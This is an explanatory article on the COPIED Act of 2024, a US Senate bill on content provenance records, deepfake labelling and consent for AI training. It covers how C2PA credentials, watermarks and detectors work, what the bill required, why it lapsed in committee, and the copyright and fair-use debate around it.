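# The COPIED Act of 2024 and Why Congress Did Not Pass It

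## What the bill was and the problem it addressed

The *Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act* (2024), or COPIED Act, was a United States Senate bill about records of where digital content comes from and the use of content carrying such records to train artificial intelligence (AI). Senator Maria Cantwell introduced it with Senators Marsha Blackburn and Martin Heinrich on 11 July 2024. The Senate numbered it S. 4674 and referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (Congressional Record, 2024). The committee never sent it to the full Senate, and it lapsed when the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025. The sponsors reintroduced it later that year, and a draft AI bill of 2026 also included the proposal.

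The bill would have directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to work with industry on voluntary standards for marking and detecting AI-made content. Companies selling tools that create or alter content would have had two years to give users a way to attach a record of its origin. The bill would have barred large platforms from removing that record, and anyone from knowingly removing it as part of a deceptive business practice. It would also have required the owner's consent for commercial use of works carrying the record to train AI or generate synthetic content. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general could have enforced these rules. Owners of the works could have sued over violations of the removal ban and the consent requirement.

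In Section 2 of the bill, the sponsors said that people were finding it harder to judge the nature, origin and authenticity of digital content, that AI developers disclosed too little about their training material, and that the industry had no agreed standards. They said journalists, publishers, broadcasters and artists suffered in particular, because AI systems learned from their work and then produced material that competed with it. To address both deception and creators' lack of control and pay, the bill relied on a record that stays with the work.

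### Three ways of telling where content comes from

Someone who wants to know where a picture came from can look for a record attached to the file or a mark hidden in the picture, or examine the picture for signs that it was generated or edited. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview published four months after Cantwell introduced the bill, covers all three methods.

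The bill used the term "content provenance information" for machine-readable information that documents the origin and history of a piece of digital content. For a picture, this might include the camera or program that made it, the date, and any later edits. The information is usually stored in the file's metadata, which can hold plenty of detail, and a digital signature can reveal tampering. But metadata is easy to lose because it is separate from the pixels or sound.

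Watermarking puts the information into the content. A program might change the least significant bit of chosen pixels, a difference too small to see. For text, it might make a language model favour words from a secret list, so that a detector can later measure how often those words appear. Repeating a mark across an image makes it harder to erase but leaves less room for information. Determined opponents can often still remove it. NIST cited a proof, supported by several experiments, that adding noise to an image and then removing the noise erases any watermark that changes the pixels only slightly. Marks that shape the whole generation process may be harder to remove, though researchers have removed some of those too. Text is harder to mark than images because it has less room for a mark and small changes are more noticeable.

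Detection here means using software to look for traces of generation or editing after the fact. It needs no cooperation from whoever made the file, so it can work on unmarked content. However, it gives the user an estimate rather than the history a signed record would provide.

NIST concluded that none of these techniques fully solves the problem on its own, and that most might be years away from widespread use on mobile devices.

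### The industry standard, C2PA

The main system for attached records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that Microsoft and others founded in 2021. It drew on Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative and on Project Origin, a BBC and Microsoft effort. Google, Meta and Amazon also take part. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, a summary of a security analysis by Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), points out that C2PA's system is not a government or international standard. The bill did not mention C2PA, so NIST and its partners could have built on its work or taken a different approach.

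According to C2PA's explainer, a camera or program first writes statements, called assertions, about when and where the file originated, what changes followed, and whether AI took part. It also computes a hash, a short string that no longer matches if anyone alters the protected content. It then signs the assertions and hash with a private cryptographic key. The result is a manifest, commonly called a Content Credential. To check the file, a tool recomputes the hash, verifies the signature, looks up the signer on a list of trusted ones, and shows the viewer a badge or a history.

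A valid signature ties the statements to a particular key and shows that nobody has changed them since signing, but it does not certify that they are true. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) treats this distinction as basic to the design.

### One photograph, from camera to feed

If a newspaper photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports C2PA, the camera signs the file immediately. The picture desk can then check that the file came from a camera with a trusted key and that the protected parts have not changed since. The first consumer camera to support C2PA was Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023.

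That assurance depends on the key and the checking tool. Adam Horshack demonstrated how to make a Nikon Z6 III sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Golaszewski and colleagues found that, months later, one of Adobe's tools still reported the signature as valid, while another certified tool reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation. The team also changed the GPS location in a picture from a Google Pixel 10 Pro without the checking tool detecting it, because the specification allows some fields to be left unprotected. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*, a 2026 summary of the company's own research, says that conventional offline cameras cannot provide high-confidence results and that better ones will need secure hardware.

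At the newspaper, an editor crops and brightens the picture. If the editing software supports C2PA, it adds both steps to the picture's history and signs again. Otherwise, the history omits them, although whoever signs next implicitly vouches for the edits.

When the newspaper then posts the picture on a social network, the record often disappears. Screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths strip credentials, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A reader can learn very little from a missing credential, because the platform may have removed it, the camera may never have written one, or a forger may have left it out. An invisible watermark can help if the newspaper embedded one that leads to a stored copy of the manifest. Microsoft found that linking the two methods this way allows high-confidence checking even after someone has removed the attached record.

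The platform must also read the record and show it to people. In March 2026 the online publication Indicator tested how social networks label AI output. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, explains the results. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. Pinterest missed Google's images, which used a different version of the C2PA specification. Instagram recognised some images from Meta's AI tool that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, because Meta had put its label in a different metadata field. The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's content decisions, expressed concern at reports that only some of Meta's own AI output is properly labelled. Platforms have still been moving towards the standard, and TikTok joined the coalition's steering committee in July 2026 (C2PA, 2026).

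A suspicious reader who finds no label on the flood picture might turn to a detector. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WildAIGC-Bench*, tested 24 detectors on 600 AI-generated or edited images that had circulated online, many of them as supposed evidence of real events, and on 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. The ten purely visual detectors caught on average about 28 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flagged about 12 per cent of the genuine photographs. Large general-purpose models did better. The best, Gemini-3.8-Flash, caught 60 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flagged fewer than 2 per cent of the genuine photographs. Small edits are particularly hard to detect. In one case, somebody removed two parked vehicles from a photograph, left most of the scene unchanged, and submitted it as proof that a fire hazard had been cleared. The sample contains only fakes that somebody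 documented, so these figures are not error rates for the internet as a whole.

If somebody reposts the flood picture two years later as news of a different storm, a detector that correctly calls it a real photograph is no help, because the photograph is real and only the caption is false. Yu and colleagues make this distinction between a false claim and a fabricated image. An attached record could help by showing the original date, though Golaszewski and colleagues found that an attacker can replace C2PA's trusted timestamp without detection.

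The bill addressed the weak point in the middle of this process, when a large platform receives a picture and separates it from its history. It would have banned that removal and had NIST research countermeasures to tampering. No law of this kind could make the original statements true, and this one let users decide whether to attach a record.

### The sponsors and the Senate's AI work in 2024

Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, chaired the committee that received the bill, and Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, was a member. Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, belonged to the Senate's bipartisan AI Working Group. They emphasized different concerns in the Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Cantwell, Blackburn, Heinrich Introduce Legislation to Increase Transparency, Combat AI Deepfakes*. Cantwell wanted to put creators "back in control of their content". Blackburn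 spoke about people who imitate performers without consent and profit from it. Heinrich called deepfakes, meaning realistic but misleading synthetic media, a threat to democracy and to Americans' safety.

Heinrich's working group had spent the previous year considering what Congress should do about AI. Its other members were Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Miller, Lennett and Hendrix (2024) reported in *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* that the group held nine "AI Insight Forums" in the autumn of 2023 and published a 31-page roadmap on 15 May 2024. The roadmap's many recommendations included $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research and development, a comprehensive data privacy law and transparency requirements for AI.

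The senators' roadmap was a set of recommendations to the Senate's existing committees, not a bill. Each committee would write legislation in its own field. Fechner, Shapanka and Klein (2024), in *Bipartisan Senate AI Roadmap Released*, contrasted the roadmap with Europe's approach, because the senators neither proposed nor contemplated a comprehensive AI law.

The COPIED Act followed eight weeks later and fits that plan. The law firm Mintz, in *Bipartisan Group of Senators Introduce Bill to Address AI Deepfakes*, matched it to three concerns in the roadmap: deepfakes that spread disinformation, the lack of a coherent approach to transparency about synthetic content, and "consent and disclosure" when developers train AI on other people's work. The bill and the roadmap share these subjects, but the sponsors did not mention the roadmap in their press release. Two similar bills, the AI Labeling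 Act of 2023 and the Advisory for AI-Generated Content Act, were already before the Commerce Committee.

### How a Senate bill becomes law

A new Senate bill normally goes first to the committee that handles its subject. The COPIED Act dealt with NIST standards and online platforms, so it went to the Commerce Committee, whose subjects include communications, interstate commerce, consumer products, technology policy, and standards and measurement. The committee may hold a hearing on a bill. If the chair decides to move the bill forward, the committee holds a markup, a meeting at which members propose amendments and vote on whether to report the bill (send it to the full Senate).

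A reported bill then goes on the Senate's calendar. The Senate can pass it quickly if no senator objects. Otherwise the leadership has to find time for debate, and ending debate usually takes 60 of the 100 votes. The House of Representatives must pass the same text before the bill goes to the president, who can sign or veto it.

The early steps can take months, as they did for another AI bill from 2024. According to the legislative tracker LegiList, the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee on 18 April, the committee voted to report it on 31 July, and it reached the calendar only on 18 December. About two weeks of the Congress then remained. The committee also reported S. 3959, a bill on security checks for transport workers, with a rewritten text. The Senate took it up without objection, according to the Congressional Record, and it became law. A proposal can also become law as part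 of a larger bill. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Legislative Activities Report* (2025), 60 bills from the 118th Congress became law this way, in whole or in part, while seven that the committee reported or released became law on their own.

S. 4674 did not advance past referral to committee. It is on the committee's list of 501 bills received over the two years, but it is not marked as reported or released. The committee reported or released only 60 of those bills, about one in eight.

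Each Congress lasts two years, and unfinished bills do not carry over to the next one. The COPIED Act had been before the Senate for less than six months when the 118th Congress ended. A member can reintroduce a lapsed bill under a new number, but it must be referred to committee again, even if a committee had already approved it.

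## What the bill required on labelling and deepfakes

Sections 3 to 6(b) of the COPIED Act dealt with labelling, but they would not have required anyone to label anything, and they would not have banned deepfakes.

Section 3 defines synthetic content broadly. Content counts as "synthetic" if algorithms generated all of it, and as "synthetically-modified" if algorithms significantly changed it. Both definitions give AI as only one example of an algorithm, so a photograph heavily edited with ordinary software could qualify. The bill does not define "significantly".

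### NIST's work, with and without the bill

Under section 4 of the bill, NIST would have set up a public-private partnership to help develop voluntary standards that industry could agree on. The standards would have covered watermarking, provenance information, detecting synthetic content, and using data to train AI. The partnership would also have worked out how to evaluate detection and labelling tools, partly through red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. NIST would have run prize competitions with the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, for better detectors and for defences against tampering. It would have had to consult the heads of the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office.

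Section 5 added a research programme on how well these technologies work and resist tampering. It also gave NIST a year to carry out a public education campaign on synthetic content, "including deepfakes". The word "deepfake" otherwise appeared only in the bill's title and in section 3, which defined it as synthetic or synthetically-modified content that seems authentic to a reasonable person and creates a false impression. No ban or penalty depended on that definition.

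The bill set no deadline for the standards and authorised no money for them, but toolmakers' duties would have begun two years after it became law, whether or not NIST's partners had agreed on anything by then. Toolmakers would only have had to take the standards "into consideration", so a company could have looked at a NIST-backed standard and chosen something else.

Under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, NIST did some of the work the bill called for. Its November 2024 overview of synthetic content surveys methods but sets no standards. The bill's standards would have been voluntary, but toolmakers would have had a legal duty to consider them.

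### What toolmakers had to offer

Section 6(a) covered tools whose primary purpose was to create synthetic or synthetically-modified content, such as image generators and voice cloners. Anyone who made such a tool available for a commercial purpose would have had to enable users to attach information showing that the output was synthetic.

The bill would also have required tools for creating or substantially modifying "covered content" to let users attach provenance information to their own work. It defined covered content as a digital representation of any copyrightable work, so the requirement would have included photo editors, music software and arguably word processors.

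If a user chose to attach the information, the toolmaker had to take "reasonable security measures", as far as technically feasible, to keep it machine-readable and hard to remove, alter or separate from the content. A company that attached only signed metadata might have had trouble showing that it had done enough, because a screenshot discards metadata, though "reasonable" and "technically feasible" are open to interpretation. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) recommends combining signed metadata with a watermark.

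The weakness of an optional label is that people who want to deceive others will decline it. The option would have helped photographers show where their pictures came from more than it would have helped viewers spot fakes.

### Two bans on removing the record

Section 6(b) contained one removal ban for everyone and a stricter one for large platforms.

The general ban would have applied only to a person who knowingly removed, altered, tampered with or disabled provenance information to further an unfair or deceptive practice in commerce. It would have covered a dealer who stripped an "AI-generated" record from a picture and sold it as a genuine photograph, but not a teenager who lost the record while cropping the picture for a joke.

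The platform ban covered websites and apps with at least $50 million in annual revenue, or at least 25 million monthly users in three of the previous 12 months. A platform would have violated it by removing or altering provenance information, or by separating it from the content so that users could not reach it. The text did not require the platform to act knowingly or deceptively. The only exception was for security research that was necessary, proportionate and limited to making the platform safer. The bill had no exception for compressing files, or for deleting the location of a user's home from a picture at her request.

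Platforms usually strip records automatically while processing uploads. If the FTC had needed to prove knowledge and deception, most of that stripping would probably have continued. The stricter rule would have covered it, but would also have made platforms liable for accidental removal. Both bans would have taken effect when the bill became law, so platforms would have had to preserve records two years before toolmakers had to offer them.

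The platform ban also did not require platforms to display anything, so a platform could apparently have complied by leaving the record in the file without showing viewers a label.

### A cloned singer's voice

Suppose the bill had been law for three years. A man uses a commercial voice-cloning service to make a song in a famous singer's voice. He declines the label the service offers and posts the song on a large video platform, claiming it is a leaked single.

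Suppose a man uses an AI tool to make a fake song by a singer, declines the label the tool offers, and posts the song on a platform. Under the bill, the toolmaker would have met section 6(a) by offering the label. The man would have had no duty to accept it, and without it there would have been no provenance record for him to remove or for the platform to preserve. The platform would not have had to look for fakes, label the song or take it down, even if the singer complained.

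The singer therefore has no claim under the labelling provisions. Her voice is not a work of authorship. If the man or the service used a recording she owned that carried provenance information, the separate rule on consent for AI use might help her. Another bill, the NO FAKES Act, would have given her a right over the voice itself.

The result would be different if the song had once had a label. If the man accepted the label, then removed it and sold the song as genuine, he would have broken the general ban. If he left it on and the platform's software discarded it during the upload, the platform would have broken the separate ban on platforms, regardless of what it knew. The singer still could not have sued over the removal, because only the owner of the labelled content could, and she does not own the clone. She would have needed the FTC or a state attorney general to act.

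The sponsors and their supporters promised more than the bill required. In the Senate Commerce Committee's press release, Blackburn said the bill would "better defend" artists and performers against deepfakes. David Israelite of the National Music Publishers' Association said it "ensures that AI-generated content is clearly identified", although it only let users identify it. Moiya McTier of the Human Artistry Campaign, a creators' coalition, spoke of harmful content being "removed quickly", but the bill had no takedown rule. The committee's one-page summary, *The Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act*, refers to lawsuits to enforce "prohibitions on impersonation", but the bill contained none. Heinrich's statement that it would provide "technical tools" against deceptive content was closer to the text.

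### What copyright law already protected

The press release also went too far in claiming that no law then prohibited removing, disabling or tampering with content provenance information. Congress had passed a partial ban in 1998, as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA).

The ban, in section 1202 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code, protects "copyright management information", which includes a work's title, the names of its author and owner, the terms for using it, and numbers or links that lead to such details. Nobody may intentionally remove this information without permission if they know, or have reasonable grounds to know, that doing so will help someone infringe copyright or hide an infringement. A Content Credential that names the photographer and states her licence terms contains this kind of information.

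But the statute's list omits much of what a provenance record holds, including edits and the fact that AI generated the picture. The Register of Copyrights can add items by regulation. The statute would still require a link to infringement, though, and a fake can deceive people without infringing anyone's copyright. The sponsors would have been right to say that the law did not generally protect labels that identify content as AI-made.

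| | COPIED Act, general ban | COPIED Act, platform ban | Section 1202(b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone | Large platforms | Anyone |
| Protected information | Any content provenance information | Any content provenance information | Title, author, owner, terms of use and similar details |
| State of mind | Knowing removal | None stated | Intentional removal, with reason to know it will aid infringement |
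| Link to another wrong | Unfair or deceptive commercial practice | None | Copyright infringement |
| Main exceptions | None stated | Security research | Government investigations and security work; some broadcasters and cable systems |
| Damages in a private lawsuit | Compensation for loss | Compensation for loss | Actual loss and the violator's profits, or $2,500 to $25,000 per violation |

Existing law went further than the bill in one respect, because Section 1202 also bans knowingly supplying false copyright information to aid or hide infringement. The COPIED Act would have banned altering a record but had no specific rule against attaching a false one.

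### The dispute over removal in Doe v. GitHub

Technology companies set out their objections to broad liability for removal in *Doe v. GitHub*, a lawsuit over section 1202. Anonymous programmers had published code on GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service, under open-source licences, which commonly let others reuse code if they keep the author's name and copyright notice. The programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot and Codex, AI coding tools trained on public GitHub code. They alleged that the tools sometimes reproduced their code almost word for word and left out the notices.

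The trial court dismissed the section 1202 claim because the programmers had not shown that the tools produced an identical copy. It then let them ask the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, whether the law required one.

Two technology industry groups, Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), supported the companies in a *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025). They argued that infringing works rarely carry the original's notices, so if omitting a notice counted as removing it, almost every infringement claim could also become a section 1202 claim. The result would be a "super-copyright" with higher damages and fewer defences, since courts have not settled whether fair use applies.

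The groups cited a Texas case over 11 works, in which a court awarded $2,500 for each of 11,516 marketing emails, or $28.79 million in total. AI services handle hundreds of millions of queries a day, so a similar sum for each output could stop development "in its tracks". The groups also worried about people who crop pictures for memes and journalists who use screenshots.

In their *Appellants' Reply Brief* (2025), the programmers said they were complaining about deletion and denied asking for a general right to credit. They said the companies had copied files containing the notices and then deleted the notices, either while preparing the training data or when the tools produced code. In response to the argument about innovation, they pointed out that the defendants had recently signed licensing deals with News Corp, the Associated Press and Reddit, which suggested that AI could thrive while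 respecting copyright.

The technology industry was divided. The App Association (2025), a trade group for app developers, argued that requiring an identical copy did not fit what Congress intended. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sided with the companies. Its writer Joe Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, called the outcome a big win for internet users and programmers.

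The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on 16 September 2026. Judge Eric Miller wrote in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026) that the tools do not "remove or alter" anything, because they create new works that never contained the notices. The court did not decide whether stripping notices from training data breaks the law, because the programmers had forfeited that argument. It also did not rule out every claim based on AI output. As CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) acknowledges, a close resemblance between two works can still be evidence that someone removed a notice. The appeal did not concern the programmers' two remaining claims, which are for breach of contract.

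The industry's objection applies to only part of the COPIED Act. The general ban would have given meme-makers and journalists good protection because it covered only people who acted knowingly and engaged in a deceptive commercial practice. Owners who sued would have had to prove their losses and could not have claimed a $2,500 minimum for each of millions of outputs.

It is much stronger against the platform ban, which required neither a guilty state of mind nor any infringement. The Ninth Circuit's reading of "remove" would probably not have helped platforms much, because a social network that re-encodes a photograph starts with a file that has the record and publishes the same picture without it. The bill also banned "separating" a picture from its record.

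### How well records and watermarks survive

The case for strictly banning platforms from stripping records depends on how often they do it. *The Washington Post* tested this by uploading a video to eight major platforms, though it used only one video, which was AI-generated and carried a digital marker. According to the copy of its report in the AI Incident Database, all eight removed the marker. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was AI-made, and it put the notice in the description, where viewers could easily miss it.

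Two larger tests by Indicator measured whether platforms displayed labels. In the first, published in October 2025, Indicator made 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or about 33 per cent. Pinterest did best, at 55 per cent.

Indicator ran its second test in March 2026, using more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 per cent of what they received, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

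A label can be missing because the platform stripped the record, because it ignored the record, or because the AI tool never wrote one, so these figures do not measure how often records survived. Indicator found that Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to output from its meta.ai service. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. The bill's platform ban would have addressed only the stripping of records.

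*Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a review of each method's strengths and weaknesses, reports that watermarks survive most ordinary processing and withstand more changes than attached metadata. According to the review, the best watermarks are reliable enough to carry a notice that content is AI-generated, or a pointer to its Content Credentials, but not information on which security depends. One reason is that watermarks can be forged. If an attacker copies a watermark from one picture to another, the detector finds a valid identifier and reports the first picture's history.

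People can also deliberately remove labels, as NIST's overview explains. Tools for checking labels can be hard to find or easy to fool. In August 2026, Indicator reported that it had found detectors for only six of thirteen companies and had fooled all but one of them.

An attacker can strip the real credentials attached to a file and add fake ones, or simply paste the Content Credentials logo onto a picture. Golaszewski and colleagues warn that some of C2PA's advocates have overstated what the system can do, which could lead policymakers to trust it too much.

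## Consent for AI training, and the dispute over it

Section 6(c) of the COPIED Act would have required the owner's permission for commercial AI use of works that carried provenance information. Most legal criticism of the bill concerned this rule, because copyright law may allow the same uses without permission.

### What the rule required

The rule applied to "any person", so it covered a freelance illustrator as well as an AI company. It covered only uses with a commercial purpose, a term the bill did not define. A company training a chatbot for sale would clearly have had a commercial purpose. A university training a model for a published study probably would not have, and it is unclear whether a charity that charges for access to its model would have.

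To be liable, a person also had to use the work "knowingly", but it is unclear what they had to know. If knowing that they were using the work was enough, almost any deliberate training would have qualified. If they also had to know that the work carried provenance information, a developer that collected billions of files without reading the metadata might have escaped liability, and would have had a reason not to read it. The bill set a stricter test for works that had lost their provenance information. A user needed consent if they knew, or should have known, that someone had removed the information in violation of the bill's removal bans.

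The record had to be "attached to or associated with" the work. "Associated" might have covered a watermark that leads to a record stored elsewhere.

The rule covered training any system that uses AI "or an algorithm", which could include a spam filter or an online shop's recommendations. It also covered generating synthetic or synthetically-modified content, so someone who put a marked photograph into an AI editor and sold the result would have needed permission, even if they never trained a model.

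The bill required the owner's consent to be "express" and "informed" but defined neither word. "Express" would presumably have stopped a developer from treating silence as agreement, such as when a website had not blocked its crawler. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal was more specific. According to IAPP's *Fair use or free ride*, it required people to give consent willingly and barred companies from making consent a condition of a product or service unless the product reasonably needed it to work.

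The COPIED Act would have required the user to get the copyright owner's consent and follow the owner's terms, including any terms on payment. The bill set no standard price and did not oblige owners to offer a licence, so an owner could have refused for any reason.

Unlike the toolmakers' duties, the consent rule had no two-year delay, so it would have applied at once to works that already carried a provenance record. The bill did not address models that developers had already trained.

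### Three examples

Suppose a newspaper publishes an investigation online with a signed record naming the paper, the reporter and the date. A company downloads the article to train a chatbot that it sells. Under the bill, if the company knows about the record, it would need the paper's consent. The paper could ask for a fee, limit the licence to one model, or refuse. If the company used the article without consent, the paper could sue even if the chatbot never repeated a sentence of it.

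If the paper had never attached a record, the consent rule would not have applied, and the paper would have had only its rights under copyright law. The outcome is less clear if the article once had a record. If the company copied the article from a large social network whose software had discarded the record, the network would have broken the platform ban. The company would then have needed consent if it should have known about the violation, which might have been hard to deny if it knew that the network routinely stripped records.

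But if a reader had pasted the text into a personal blog without the record, nobody would have broken a removal ban, because the reader was not deceiving anyone in commerce. The company could have argued that the blog's copy was free to use. The newspaper would have had to reply that the record on its own website was still "associated" with that copy. People routinely copy text without its metadata, so newspapers would have faced this problem often.

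In the third example, a library scans an early edition of *Pride and Prejudice*, which is in the public domain, and attaches a record of who made the scan and when. Copyright does not protect the novel, so copyright law lets anyone train AI on it. The bill, however, covered digital representations of any work of authorship "described in section 102" of the Copyright Act. That section lists kinds of work, including literary works, so it describes the novel even though copyright does not protect it.

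In *The COPIED Act Is an End Run around Copyright Law*, written for the advocacy group Public Knowledge, Macpherson (2024) warned that this definition could include public-domain works. The legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World published a narrower reading, in which the definition covered only copyrighted works. The rest of the rule partly supports this reading, because it refers to terms set by "the owner of copyright", and nobody owns the copyright in Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*. If a court had rejected the narrower reading, the library might have counted as the owner of the scan and gained control that copyright law does not give it. A developer could have switched to an unmarked copy of the novel, but there may be only one scan of a rare manuscript.

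### Whether fair use would have applied

Fair use is the US copyright doctrine that permits some uses of a protected work without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the work's market. AI developers rely on this doctrine when they train on copyrighted material.

The bill did not mention fair use. Section 8 provided only that the Act would not "impair or in any way alter the rights of copyright owners" under other laws, and did not preserve the limits on those rights.

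One reading of the bill is that fair use would not have applied. Fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, and a newspaper suing under the COPIED Act would have been enforcing a separate right. The rule listed only one way to make a use lawful, which was to get consent and follow the owner's terms. The day after Cantwell introduced the bill, ChatGPT Is Eating the World tentatively read it this way and suggested that the sponsors redraft it if they meant something else.

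The other reading is that judges would have applied copyright law's fair use doctrine to the COPIED Act. A developer could have argued that owners' rights under the Copyright Act do not extend to fair use, and that Congress would have been explicit if it wanted to override an established doctrine. The developer could also have argued that a rule with no exception for commentary or parody might violate the First Amendment, and that courts prefer to read statutes to avoid such conflicts.

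The first reading fits the words better because Section 8 protected owners from losing rights, while the consent rule gave them a new one, so the two provisions did not conflict. If fair use applied, the rule would have added little wherever courts found training to be fair. Otherwise, owners could have attached a record to their works and required permission even for training that a court had found lawful under copyright law.

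### Who could have enforced it

Section 7 would have given the FTC the same powers, including penalties, that it has to enforce its rules on unfair or deceptive practices. State attorneys general could have sued in federal court on behalf of their residents for injunctions, damages or restitution. They would have had to notify the FTC, and could not have sued a defendant that the FTC was already suing over the same violation. If owners had won damages in their own lawsuits, the court would have subtracted that money from the state's award.

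Owners of marked works could have sought an injunction and compensation for their losses, and a court could have ordered a losing defendant to pay the owners' legal fees. Owners would have had four years to sue from when they discovered the violation or should have discovered it. Counting from discovery would have helped them, because they often cannot tell what a model was trained on. In December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Tells Calif. to Nix Copyright Disclosure* (2025), an OpenAI representative told California lawmakers that developers should not have to tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data.

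The bill did not require owners to register their works before suing. Under copyright law, owners must register a work before they can sue for infringement, as the Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2026) explains. A photographer who takes thousands of pictures and registers few of them could therefore have sued more easily under the bill.

Damages for one article among billions of documents might have been no more than a modest licence fee. An injunction could have been a bigger threat, especially if a court had ordered a company to stop using a model trained on the article. The bill did not specify whether a court could order that.

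### What supporters wanted

*Organizations in Support of Cantwell-led COPIED Act*, published by Senator Maria Cantwell's office, collects statements from 17 organisations. Most emphasised transparency and deepfakes. Only the National Association of Broadcasters explicitly praised the requirement for "express consent and compensation" when AI companies use its members' news. It also welcomed the limits on using that news to create competing content.

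The performers' union SAG-AFTRA wanted its members to be able to trace fake versions of themselves and "go after" the people responsible, which is an argument for provenance. The consent rule would have helped performers less because it protected works, not faces or voices.

Music groups were concerned about both provenance and consent. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) called provenance a "fundamental building block" for enforcing creators' rights and accused AI companies of profiting from unlicensed recordings. It praised the bill for making AI development more visible but did not mention the consent rule. The Nashville Songwriters Association International liked the prospect of cheaper lawsuits in local courts. The Artist Rights Alliance supported "transparency and choice", and the Human Artistry Campaign, which also represents creators outside music, complained that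 technology companies "use our art without consent".

The News/Media Alliance, a news publishers' group with more than 2,200 members, offered to help "refine and advance" the bill so that it would adequately protect publishers. Smaller newspapers and their associations spoke mainly about deepfakes and readers' trust. The consumer group Public Citizen argued that people have a right to know when they are dealing with AI-generated content, but did not discuss payment for creators.

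Two more groups appear in the Senate Commerce Committee's press release for the 2025 version, *Cantwell, Blackburn, Heinrich Reintroduce Bipartisan Bill to Increase Transparency*. The Television Academy welcomed a way for owners to act when somebody uses their content without permission. NewsGuild-CWA, a journalists' union, wanted workers' rights to be central to the use of AI. The consent rule would not necessarily have given journalists control over the use of their work, because a newspaper usually owns what its staff write. The paper would have decided whether to license an article and could have kept the fee.

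### The conflict with copyright law

Public Knowledge called the COPIED Act "the wrong bill, at the wrong time, from the wrong policymakers". Its main objection was that owners could override fair use by attaching a provenance record to their work. It also warned that the rule would affect much more than AI training, and that a reviewer who quoted a book and then used an AI grammar checker or translator on the review might break the law. The group raised similar concerns about documentaries, podcasts, news reporting and parody.

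Of these examples, an AI translation is stronger than a review with a few corrected commas, which would probably not count as "synthetically-modified" because that term required significant changes. A documentary maker could have shown a marked clip unaltered without needing consent under the bill, but might have needed it after substantially changing the clip with software. A satirist who sold an AI-altered version of a marked news photograph would have needed permission from the photograph's owner, who might be the target of the satire. The bill's supporters did not address this problem in their statements. An express fair use exception would have solved much of it, but would also have let AI developers argue that their training was fair use.

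*COPIED Act of 2024* (2024), a paper from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, added a constitutional argument. Copyright restricts speech by limiting what people can copy, and fair use reduces that restriction, so a similar rule without fair use could raise First Amendment problems. This argument is most convincing for parody and commentary. It is less clear how far the First Amendment protects copying works to train a commercial model.

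### The cost of getting permission

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The COPIED Act's Copyright Poison Pill* argued that the consent rule would effectively stop developers from training on the open web. The think tank pointed out that the bill had no exception for research that analyses large collections of text and data. It also thought the rule would favour the largest AI companies, which can afford licences and lawsuits. It wanted Congress to keep NIST's work on standards and remove the liability for training.

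The claim that the bill would have stopped development is overstated, at least for its early years. The rule covered only works marked with a provenance record, which most of the web lacked. It also applied only to commercial uses, so it would not have covered non-commercial research. The foundation also objected that owners had no way to give broad consent, but the bill did not prevent them from publishing a general licence for AI training.

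Its concern about competition is harder to answer. The bill would have encouraged people to mark their works, so the supply of unmarked material would probably have shrunk. A start-up would then have had to negotiate with many owners or do without their works, while its largest competitors could sign deals with major publishers.

Rights holders reply that licensing is already practical. News/Media Alliance (2025) told the White House that voluntary licences can speed up AI development by giving companies well-organised data and more certainty about their investments. Pritt (2025), a lawyer representing authors, told a Senate subcommittee that the market for training data was "robust and growing".

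Deals with large publishers do not show that a developer could license work from every blogger and photographer. According to the Congressional Research Service, scholars disagree about whether collective organisations, like those that manage music rights, could solve this. The Copyright Office concluded in May 2025 that voluntary licensing is sometimes feasible, and noted that developers had trained some AI systems entirely on licensed or public-domain works. It recommended letting the market develop without government intervention for now.

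### The technology industry's position

The large technology companies and their main trade groups appear to have made no public statement about the COPIED Act by name, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft and Adobe among the companies, and CCIA, Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, TechNet, BSA and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) among the trade groups. SIIA endorsed seven of the AI bills that the Commerce Committee approved in July 2024, but the COPIED Act was not in the group the committee approved.

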